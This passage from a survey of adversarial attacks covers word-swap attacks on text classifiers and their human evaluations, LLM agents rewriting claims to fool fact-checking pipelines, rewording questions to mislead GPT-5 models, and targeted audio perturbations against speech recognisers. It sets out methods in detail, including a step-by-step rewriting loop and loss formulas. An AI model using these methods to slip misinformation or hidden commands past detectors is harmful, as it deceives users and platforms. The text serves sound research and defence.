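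A filter's occasional errors matter more here than in ordinary use, because an attack keeps searching until something passes and so tends to find them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests this by attacking the filters themselves. According to Chiang and Lee, it replaces words with antonyms while keeping the sentence embedding as close to the original as possible.

### What readers thought of the altered texts

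Most attack papers include some human evaluation, but often with very few participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted the participants in earlier studies. TextFooler's evaluation had two participants, and BAE's and BERT-Attack's had three each. TextBugger's had 297, but it assessed naturalness only word by word.

The question put to human judges also affects the result. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They therefore asked whether the changes preserve the meaning, and highlighted the characters that differed. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers therefore added an explanation and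 an example before the main study.

Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per attack and dataset, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum score for treating the meaning as preserved. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In a separate test with one-sentence film reviews, people judged whether each text was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, although 43% of TextFooler's sentences were judged real.

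The researchers then used human ratings to reset the filters. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 from a different sentence encoder, and added a grammar checker. With these settings, average ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word filter caused most of that drop. When they removed it and kept the other two, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%.

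This experiment also shows that TextFooler did much more damage than genetic search in the previous section's comparison because its filters were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, genetic search succeeded slightly more often on one-sentence reviews, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's loose settings and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It still needed more than 40 times as many queries.

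The strict figures are an unreliable measure of BERT's weakness because they could be too low or too high. Hauser and colleagues note that such high thresholds also reject swaps that people accept, so the true rate for this kind of attack could be higher. But Chiang and Lee found that many of the surviving changes were wrong verb forms that LanguageTool had failed to detect. The paper's opening example changes "skip the film" to "skip the films", which barely affects the meaning but isn't a synonym swap.

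### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had workers judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, they showed ten workers 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 pairs in short fragments of text. They counted a swap as valid if its average score was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"). In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which had the strictest sentence-encoder threshold of the four (0.936).

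They then estimated how many whole texts were valid, on the rule that every swap in a text has to be. If a share *p* of swaps is valid and *p*(*i*) is the proportion of successful attacks that make *i* swaps, the estimate is

Σ *p*(*i*) · *p*ⁱ

With *p* at 24%, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three about 1%. Overall, roughly 4% of successful TextFooler attacks and 1% of successful BAE attacks preserve meaning, which is why the paper reports that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't.

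That figure assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. The authors accept that this is false, but they think the error makes the attacks look better than they are. The rule itself matters more, because it rejects a long review for one odd word even if nobody would misread the review. The figure therefore measures whether the exact meaning was preserved, and is little evidence of whether the original label is still correct.

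Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the label. They showed 378 people a mixture of original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, with the altered ones coming from nine word-swapping attacks. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Some of the results were:

| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected alteration |
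|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. The results varied widely between attacks. People labelled BAE's texts little better than if they had guessed, while TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as the originals. Together with the low scores that Hauser and colleagues found for TextFooler's swaps, this suggests that TextFooler usually damages a review without reversing its sentiment.

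The suspicion figures probably overstate how often people would suspect altered texts in everyday reading. The questionnaire began by explaining what computer-altered text was, and half of the texts in its first part had been altered, so participants were looking for alterations. They suspected 87% of the altered texts to which they gave the lowest clarity rating, compared with 26% of those to which they gave the highest. Changing more words raised suspicion but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label.

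Other studies help to explain why results vary so much. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that people's accuracy on altered IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. These reviews are long, and the paper suggests that length makes differences harder for readers to spot. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tried to fool a classifier by swapping words in film reviews under strict rules. Other readers judged that only 58% of the texts that fooled it had kept their sentiment. Fooling a classifier without changing a text's sentiment is therefore hard for people too, and a better search program wouldn't remove all of that difficulty.

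### What AdvGLUE threw away

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark called AdvGLUE by running published attacks on standard language tests and filtering the results. They discarded around 90% of the resulting examples because, according to the abstract, these either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. This figure looks like strong evidence against the attacks.

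Wang and colleagues' filtering figures imply that readers clearly saw a changed label in roughly 4 to 12 of every 100 examples that the attacks produced. Automatic filters first removed about 60% to 80% of the examples, because they didn't also fool two other models or because they changed more than 15% of the words. Neither reason shows that the meaning had changed. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues rejected 30% to 40% of these because fewer than four annotators agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators agreed on a different label from the original. Many of the examples that the automatic filters removed might also have failed the annotators' check, but they were never put through it.

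Human judges still rejected half or more of the remaining examples. The misspelling attack, TextBugger, did best. On film-review sentences, annotators' agreement about its unfiltered examples was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for TextFooler, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers notice typos but can usually still tell what the writer meant.

Models scored much lower on the finished benchmark than on the ordinary tests. BERT's average fell from 85.8 to 33.7, and that of DeBERTa, the best of the ten models tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. The benchmark's examples were chosen because they had already fooled several models, so these scores don't estimate how often a new attack would work. They do show that some valid adversarial examples exist and transfer between models.

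### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks haven't solved the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures. Human judges found that 7% of a sample of its texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The 7% was the lowest result of any team in that round of evaluation. The sample contained only fact-checking texts, nearly all aimed at a model given extra training to resist attacks. The paper attributes the changed meanings to masked language models and the nonsense to the attack's deletion of words. The first explanation fits the low scores of BERT-Attack and BAE.

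*LBA* used GPT-4o to judge the output of five hard-label attacks on BERT. On one-sentence film reviews, the attacks scored 60.6% to 66.2% for preserved meaning and 28.4% to 38.0% for fluency. The attacks were allowed very few queries, which probably made the texts worse. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reported good results from automatic scores, ChatGPT and human raters, but it had only four raters.

A more useful approach is to check a sample first and drop the methods that too often change the meaning. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) did this with claims that a language model had rewritten using 23 persuasion techniques. An annotator judged 690 claims, 30 per technique, and the researchers excluded the eight techniques that kept the original verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The other fifteen kept it in 90.2% of cases. In most of the remaining failures, the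 annotator no longer had enough information to decide, and few claims had flipped between true and false.

Current models are still sensitive to changes in wording that pass a strict check of meaning. Sharma and colleagues altered only the questions given to ten language models that answer from supplied documents. Under their two-way entailment test, in which a language model judges whether the meaning is the same, the attacks still made the answers less faithful to the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Their methods reword the question, except for one that adds up to three tokens to the end. They treat that result as equivalent because the extra tokens carry no information.

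### When the meaning changes and the answer doesn't

All these tests check whether a model keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. A model could pass them by ignoring most of its input. The opposite test changes the meaning and checks that the answer changes too. A model that keeps its answer anyway has the fault Jia and Liang called overstability.

Changing a negation or a number is an obvious way to change what a text means. "The trial found no benefit" and "the trial found a benefit" share nearly all their words, and a model that relies on topic words may treat them alike. AdvGLUE includes hand-made tests of this sort. On questions about negation and the order of events, BERT scored 16.3% and T5, a language model from Google, scored 69.0%. On questions that need reasoning about quantities, both scored 23.2%, and the best model scored 52.1%. Those questions have three possible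 answers, so guessing would get about a third right. All these models are older than today's large language models, which may do much better.

A model may score low on such questions because they are hard, not because it failed to react to a change. A *contrast set* isolates the failure to react. Its writers slightly edit an ordinary test item to reverse the correct answer, for example by adding "not" or replacing "before" with "after". The model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so it gets none if it gives the same answer twice.

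Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to give the same answer after every word swap that a sentence encoder accepts as preserving meaning. The encoder accepts some antonyms, so the training would make the classifier ignore some changes that should alter its answer. The classifier would appear robust against word-swapping attacks but become worse at distinguishing texts with different meanings.

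In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) raise a related objection to the definition of robustness that language researchers borrowed from work on images. That definition covers only small changes to the original text, which they consider a narrow part of how language works. They propose *semantic robustness*, which they define by the biases it should induce in a model and consider closer to what people mean by being faithful to what a text says. To test it, they generated sentences from templates. They found that semantic robustness is harder to achieve but can improve performance on complex linguistic phenomena where models that are robust in the older sense fail.

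### Does the change have to be invisible?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that much of this debate is misdirected, because researchers use adversarial texts for several purposes, including security, evaluation and explaining models, and mix up the requirements of each. In their view, security research should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want. They collected a set of such tasks, called Advbench, and built a simple attack from hand-written rules, which they found more practical than earlier methods.

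The objection has merit, because some attackers don't need to hide their changes from readers. A spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" only needs the reader to understand the offer. Someone posting abuse may even want the disguise to be obvious. Morris and colleagues note that people who download an illegally copied document may know that the uploader altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it.

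Dyrmishi and colleagues reply, in effect, that many attacks have to fool a person after fooling the filter. A phishing email full of strange words may reach the inbox but persuade nobody. They agree, though, that the right criteria depend on the threat, and say they don't aim to call any particular attack worse than its authors claimed. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest. Both want researchers to say who the attacker is and what the text has to achieve.

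For spam, abuse and illegal advertising, the altered text must keep its purpose and its correct label, but it doesn't matter if readers notice the changes. This is the loosest standard, and under it misspellings are a serious threat. The low scores for naturalness hardly matter. Reversed meanings still do, because turning an insult into a compliment changes both its purpose and its correct label.

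Phishing messages and false news must keep their deceptive claim and read as though an ordinary person wrote them. A student who disguises copied work must keep the argument intact and the grammar correct. For these uses, TextFooler's original success rates greatly overstate the danger. The 5% to 15% that Morris and colleagues measured under strict filters is a better guide to what word-swapping could achieve against BERT, though attackers who can rewrite whole sentences could exceed that figure.

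In another kind of attack, the victim unknowingly passes on altered text, such as a payment instruction sent through a translation system. The change has to be invisible on the page, and the hidden characters that Boucher and colleagues studied meet that requirement better than any synonym.

A developer checking whether a model is reliable for honest users needs the strictest test of meaning, because a different answer isn't a fault if the question's meaning has changed. Two-way entailment, with people checking a sample of the judge's decisions, is suitable. The developer should also run contrast sets, since a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

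## What changes when a language model rewrites the whole sentence?

The attacks described so far mostly keep the original sentence and edit words or letters inside it. A rewriting attack replaces the whole sentence. "The committee rejected the plan" can become "the plan failed to win the committee's support", which synonym swaps alone would never produce. The attacker searches through sentences, and a single step can change the vocabulary, grammar and length together. This takes fewer queries because the attacker doesn't have to test words one by one. But a limit on the number of changed words no longer makes sense, so judging whether an attack is valid depends on how well someone checks that the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

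### Paraphrases made to a pattern

In 2018, it was hard to get a program to paraphrase well. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network on more than 50 million pairs of sentences, each containing an English sentence and a version that software had translated back from Czech. A parser identified the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the network learned to paraphrase a given sentence to fit a target structure.

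One attack on classifiers paraphrases each sentence using ten common sentence structures. A sentence counts as broken if any paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which an LSTM classifier misclassified. The attack broke 41.8% of film-review sentences, while translation into Czech and back, which mostly swaps words, broke 20.2%. Crowd workers gave the original label to 77.1% of a sample of the successful paraphrases, so valid paraphrases broke roughly a third of the sentences. Some structures didn't suit the sentence, as when "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes".

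This network paraphrased text without any information from the classifier. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used the classifier's feedback in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. Their attack, TREPAT, prompts a language model to rephrase a text, splits the result into separate changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and combines the changes that most lower the classifier's score. They allowed 50 queries per text because social media platforms limit how much one user can post.

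Attacks that test every word fail on long texts when they are limited to 50 queries. On news articles averaging 709 words, BERT-Attack used all 50 queries every time and never fooled a BERT classifier. TREPAT succeeded on 18.5% of the articles, and on 30% when it used each rephrasing whole. Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-swapping attack. Where they had a preference, they chose TREPAT for preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. TREPAT's texts may still have changed the meaning, because the linguists only judged which attack preserved it better. For fact-checking claims, they found the word-swapping attack's language more natural.

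### Ten attempts against a fact-checker

TREPAT needs the classifier's scores, but many services show only a verdict. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four fact-checking pipelines that answered only "true" or "false". These pipelines first search for evidence and then compare the claim with it. A rewrite can cause a mistake at either stage, and the attacker can't see which stage failed.

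Two of the pipelines, Verifact and ICL, came from academic work and combined Google searches with a language model (GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B respectively). The third was Perplexity's commercial Sonar model, which searches the web in real time. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. The attack works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim.
2. A program checks that the rewrite has a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.61 to the original and a BERTScore of at least 0.77. GPT-4o must also judge that the core assertion is unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini that the text is fluent.
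3. The pipeline gives its verdict.
4. If the rewrite fails any check or doesn't change the verdict, a second GPT-4o agent studies all the failed attempts and revises the rewriter's instructions.

The attacker could query the pipeline ten times per claim. Bethany and colleagues used 500 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. An earlier version of the study, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), specifies that the success rates count only claims the pipeline got right before the attack.

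| Pipeline | Accuracy before attack | Best word- or letter-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

The attack costs 30 to 50 cents per claim and needs no training. It isn't specific to fact-checking, so a phone scammer could reword a script in much the same way.

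The comparison with older attacks is uneven because only the rewriter worked on the real pipeline from the start. TextFooler, TextBugger and the other two need probabilities, which these pipelines don't output, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a surrogate, a classifier trained on political claims, and relied on transfer to the real pipelines. As the TextFooler results on IMDB showed, such edits often transfer poorly.

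Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting explains most of the gap, because it succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims on the three modern pipelines even with fixed instructions. Learning from rejections therefore isn't the main cause. But the rewriter with fixed instructions could still try up to ten versions on the real pipeline, so the result doesn't fully separate the benefit of rewriting from that of direct access. Running the rewriter against the same surrogate would be a fairer test.

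### Which pipelines were easiest to fool?

Bethany and colleagues link a pipeline's vulnerability to how it finds evidence. Word matching fails when the words change, while live search is less affected. They also link vulnerability to how closely the search and the comparison work together, and suggest that more accurate pipelines are harder to fool.

The evidence for word matching is the strongest, but the 97.02% figure overstates how much the attack helps a propagandist who wants a false claim rated "true". ClaimBuster often replied that it didn't have enough information, and the study counted those replies as wrong answers.

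Accuracy is a weaker explanation, because Verifact was more accurate than ICL but also easier to fool. About 85% of the claims in the full dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score about as well as Perplexity. The four pipelines also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which property matters most.

### Simplifying the claim first

The successful rewrites had a recognisable style. They were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. They contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". They were also more predictable to a language model than the originals were, so a perplexity filter designed to catch strange text wouldn't stop them.

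Bethany and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the pipeline checked it. They told it to keep the facts but remove needless complexity and vague qualifiers. Attack success fell to 10.57% on ICL (a relative reduction of 65.18%), 20.77% on Verifact, 10.43% on Perplexity and 58.28% on ClaimBuster.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers applied it to rewrites that had already succeeded, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. Removing qualifiers could also harm honest users. If someone writes that a minister "reportedly" resigned, the simplifier may drop "reportedly", and the pipeline will then check a stronger claim than the person made.

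### Does a hedged claim say the same thing?

The same problem affects the attack's success rates. A claim and its hedged version fail the two-way entailment test from the previous section, because "the minister reportedly resigned" doesn't imply that the minister resigned. Hedging can make a false claim true, although it normally leaves a true claim true. When a pipeline's verdict on a false claim changes to "true", the new verdict may therefore be correct for the new wording.

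*CAMOUFLAGE* includes nine successful rewrites, most of which weaken or change the original claim. One false claim begins "They passed the flu off as COVID-19". Its rewrite begins "There is a narrative suggesting that" and reports that some people hold this view. Such a narrative does exist, so "true" is a defensible verdict. Another rewrite turns a law that "barred" sheriffs from having military equipment into a proposal to restrict them from having it.

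Other examples are more convincing. A false claim that Harvard pays no tax on its endowment became a smoother sentence calling the endowment tax-exempt, and the pipeline accepted it. "CO2 is not a pollutant", which the dataset labels true, became "CO2 is generally not considered a pollutant", and the verdict changed to "false". That rewrite is hedged too, but hedging a true claim shouldn't make it false. More complex wording is less of a problem than hedging because a sentence can become harder to read and still make the same claim.

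Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that people didn't check the successful rewrites, so it isn't known how many are valid. Three graduate students did judge 200 other pairs of claims, which the researchers used to set the similarity thresholds. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was 1.0 for fluency but 0.61 for meaning. With those thresholds, the full set of checks accepted no rewrite that the students had rejected, but this isn't an independent test because it used the same pairs.

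The students' instructions also had no rule about how certain a claim sounds, though they allowed differences in wording, style and level of detail and ruled out added claims. During the attack, GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged whether they kept the core assertion. Some hedged claims could still help a propagandist, since a reader may remember the rumour and forget the "reportedly", but the study didn't test this.

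### Rewording a question

Honest users also word the same question in different ways, and a reliable model should give them all the same answer. *SECA* (2025) searches for wordings that change the answer. A language model rewrites a multiple-choice question, a checker discards versions that change the meaning or read badly, and the search favours those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The original questions produced that answer less than 10% of the time in most cases, and the attack raised the rate by at least 20% on most subjects. It had less effect on subjects that mainly test knowledge, such as law.

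Sharma and colleagues adapted this attack and four others to open-ended questions about a supplied document. They kept the document fixed, so a failed search couldn't explain a wrong answer. An attack succeeded if a faithful answer became unfaithful and a language model judged the two questions equivalent. These are the success rates of the SECA method on five commercial models, using only their answers:

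| Model | Financial filings | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

They also tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters. A version of SECA that uses the model's probabilities succeeded on 14.6% to 60.7% of questions, compared with 0% to 27.3% for two word-swapping attacks. Larger models weren't consistently safer. But most models in the study are fairly small, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether large reasoning models fail the same way.

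The highest rates come from a dataset of documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge, on which GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. A model passes this test by following the document, so it can fail by giving an answer that is true in the real world. Such an answer is a fault in a system that must stick to its sources, but it means that not every failure is something the model invented.

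Many failures didn't contradict the document. In the SECA tests on commercial models, 28.7% of failures involved faulty reasoning, 22.7% were refusals or claims that the document didn't contain enough information, and 10.7% included unsupported content. In the SECA tests on open models, refusals and similar replies were more common, at 56.4% of failures, partly because the attack aimed for the reply "Unable to answer".

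Sharma and colleagues checked meaning more strictly than Bethany and colleagues did. One word-swapping attack fooled two small models almost every time when it could use any question whose cosine similarity to the original was above a threshold, set between 0.75 and 0.95. But the equivalence judge rejected 85% to 100% of those successes.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accepted some rewrites that it should have rejected. Two people reviewed 150 examples. One rejected about 19% of the rewrites that the judge had accepted, and the other rejected about 11%. Some of the printed examples show this problem. One question asked for the "initial suspected cause" of a 2017 earthquake in South Korea, and its rewrite asked for the "leading theory". According to the document, experts first suspected one fault and later disagreed about the cause, so the two questions can have different answers. MiniMax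 M2.1 answered the original correctly and declined to answer the rewrite, which counted as a successful attack.

Other rewrites kept the original meaning. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about what would probably happen after farmers drove off the hawks that were killing their chickens, but declined to answer the rewrite. The two reviewers' agreement with each other about equivalence was 0.63, no better than their agreement with the judge, so replacing the judge with a single human reviewer wouldn't settle the doubtful cases.

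## How can a recording be altered so that the recogniser writes other words and the listener hears no difference?

Small shifts in a recording's pressure readings can change the transcript while leaving the spoken words exactly the same. When a written claim is reworded, by contrast, a reader can see the difference by comparing it with the original.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* how to choose those shifts so that a recogniser writes any sentence the attacker wants. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that uses CTC. They focused on targeted attacks because a misspelled word in a transcript is of little use to an attacker.

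### From a chosen sentence to a waveform

Write *x* for the original recording, *δ* for the perturbation, *C* for the recogniser and *t* for the attacker's sentence. The attacker wants the quietest perturbation that works:

minimise the size of *δ* such that *C*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Gradient descent can't use this condition directly. The transcript either equals *t* or it doesn't, and most small changes to *δ* don't change the transcript, so there is no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with the CTC loss, which falls gradually as the target sentence becomes more probable.

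This loss depends on the summed probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to the sentence. Each such sequence is an *alignment*. In three frames, for example, "no" has five alignments: *n n o*, *n o o*, *n o –*, *n – o* and *– n o*. If *p*ᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that frame *i* has the symbol that alignment π puts there, the loss is

−log Σ_π ∏ᵢ *p*ᵢ(πᵢ)

The number of alignments grows very fast. DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second, so a 20-character sentence without double letters has about 10³² alignments over two seconds of sound. Having so many helps the attacker produce almost any sentence. The attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur, and the gradient gives more weight to the alignments that are already most probable, so the new letters tend to go where they fit the sound. The recogniser can write at most one character per frame, or 50 per second.

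The attacker also has to keep the perturbation quiet. Minimising its largest reading directly often makes the search oscillate without settling, so Carlini and Wagner minimised the sum of the squared readings and put a separate limit, τ, on loudness:

minimise ‖*δ*‖² + *c* · CTC-loss(*x* + *δ*, *t*) such that the loudness of *δ* is at most τ

The constant *c* sets how much the transcript matters compared with quietness. The attack then runs as follows:

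1. Set τ high enough to make the attack easy.
2. Calculate the gradient back through the network and the acoustic features to every pressure reading, and adjust *δ*, keeping it within the limit.
3. When the transcript matches *t* exactly, lower τ and continue from the current *δ*.
4. Stop when the search can no longer reach *t*, and keep the last version that did.

### What "31 decibels below the speech" means

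Decibels put ratios on a logarithmic scale. For amplitudes, the formula is 20 · log₁₀(ratio), so 20 dB is a factor of ten and 6 dB is about a factor of two. Carlini and Wagner compared the largest reading in the perturbation with the largest in the speech. If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the speech's, or −31 dB.

Most later papers report the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which compares the energy of the whole recording with that of the whole perturbation. Its sign is reversed, so a higher figure means quieter noise. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation held under a fixed limit tends to be more even. A perturbation that peaks 31 dB below the speech will therefore usually have a signal-to-noise ratio of less than 31 dB.

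Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong sentences for each. DeepSpeech wrote the exact chosen sentence every time, and the perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (about 18% of the speech's amplitude) to −45 dB (about 0.6%), so some perturbations were far louder than average.

Each extra character in the target phrase raised the required distortion by about 0.1 dB. Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because little distortion is needed to silence unwanted sounds. With a perturbation below −45 dB, Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech write nothing. Making it transcribe classical music as speech required a perturbation of −20 dB, and reaching the maximum of 50 characters per second required −18 dB.

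Adding a second stage makes the attack quieter. In the first stage, minimising the CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that the recogniser already outputs as the attacker wants, which makes the added sound louder than necessary. The second stage keeps the alignment found by the first and adjusts only the frames where another symbol still scores higher than the intended one. This reduced the average loudness of the added sound to −38 dB relative to the original recording, or 1.3% of its amplitude, but the altered recordings reliably fooled only a simple decoder that picks the most probable symbol for each frame.

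Carlini and Wagner's attack required full knowledge of the recogniser's weights and about an hour on one graphics card, although running ten attacks at once cut the time for each to a few minutes. A little random noise stopped the perturbations from working, and they had to be about 10 dB louder to survive it and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. None worked when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner published samples for readers to judge but ran no listening test.

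### Hiding noise under louder sound

A limit on how much each amplitude reading can change fits human hearing badly because it is the same throughout the recording. A perturbation that is inaudible under a loud vowel may be an obvious hiss in the pause after it. The limit also ignores frequency, which strongly affects what people can hear.

*Psychoacoustic masking* occurs when a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For instance, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz raises the threshold of hearing for the frequencies around it. MP3 compression uses such thresholds to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear, and an attacker can use them to decide where to add noise.

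Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, applied MP3's hearing thresholds to an attack on Kaldi, a widely used recogniser. Kaldi uses a network to estimate which speech sounds are present, then searches for the most likely words. The attack first uses a Kaldi tool to find where the sounds of the target sentence best fit the recording. It calculates a threshold for every moment and frequency, and shrinks the gradient wherever the perturbation is close to the threshold. A setting called λ lets the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels.

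Using hearing thresholds to limit the noise made the attack less accurate. On 70 recordings of speech, the attack without thresholds had a word error rate of 1.43%, measured against the attacker's sentence, but the noise exceeded the hearing thresholds by 11.62 dB on average. Applying the thresholds with λ at 20 dB reduced the excess to 7.04 dB but raised the error rate to 64.29%. Choosing a better alignment lowered the excess to 5.49 dB and the error rate to 36.43%. In another test, which allowed up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact sentence in up to 98% of cases. Running 500 steps on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes.

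The noise never fell entirely below the thresholds. Even with λ set to zero, it exceeded them by an average of about 3 dB for speech, because changing one frequency can also affect neighbouring frequencies.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the threshold part of the loss. For each short window of sound, they penalised the perturbation's level *p*(*k*) at frequency *k* only where it exceeded the masking threshold θ(*k*):

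masking loss = average over *k* of max(*p*(*k*) − θ(*k*), 0)

If the masking threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, noise at 46 dB adds 6 to the masking loss and noise at 38 dB adds nothing. Minimising this loss together with the recogniser's loss from the start didn't work well, so the attack has two stages. The first finds a small perturbation that produces the wanted sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes the limit on individual readings and adds the masking loss. The program increases the weight of the masking loss every 20 steps if the recogniser still writes the wanted sentence, and reduces it every 50 steps if it doesn't.

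The attack targeted Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google. Lingvo has no CTC alignments for an attacker to exploit, but it still transcribed the attacker's sentence perfectly in all 1,000 attacks, so those alignments are helpful but not essential. By comparison, it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. Each of the attacker's sentences was about as long as the one it replaced, which made the task easier.

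Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online and gave each one of three tests:

| Test | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listener calls the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Listener picks the original as more natural than the clip | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |

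Masking made a large difference. When listeners heard a single clip on its own, the gap between 19% and 23% wasn't statistically significant. But when they could compare the clip with the original, they often noticed a difference, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

### Searching without the weights

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can use a genetic search, as with text. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used one to attack a small network that sorts one-second clips into short commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The search ran for up to 500 rounds, adding random noise to copies of a clip instead of swapping words. The noise changed only the lower eight of the 16 bits that store each audio sample.

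The researchers tried to make the recogniser label each of 500 clips as each of nine other words, and succeeded in 87% of cases, with a median time of 37 seconds. Then 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They gave the original word for 89%, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. People sometimes mishear unaltered one-second clips too, and the study included none for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong labels were due to the attack.

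Choosing between ten words is much easier than producing a sentence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, adapted the genetic search to full recognisers but tried only to cause mistakes, because they considered it too hard to force a chosen sentence. Even with fairly loud noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, word error rates reached only 11% to 25%, compared with 3% to 6% on clean speech. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well black-box attacks work on systems that transcribe whole sentences.

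### Whisper and newer recognisers

White-box attacks have kept working as recognisers have improved. In the same comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on all 100 recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios of 32 to 40 dB, against every recogniser built on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. These recognisers included versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained on transcripts. On two older LSTM recognisers, the attack succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings and needed louder noise.

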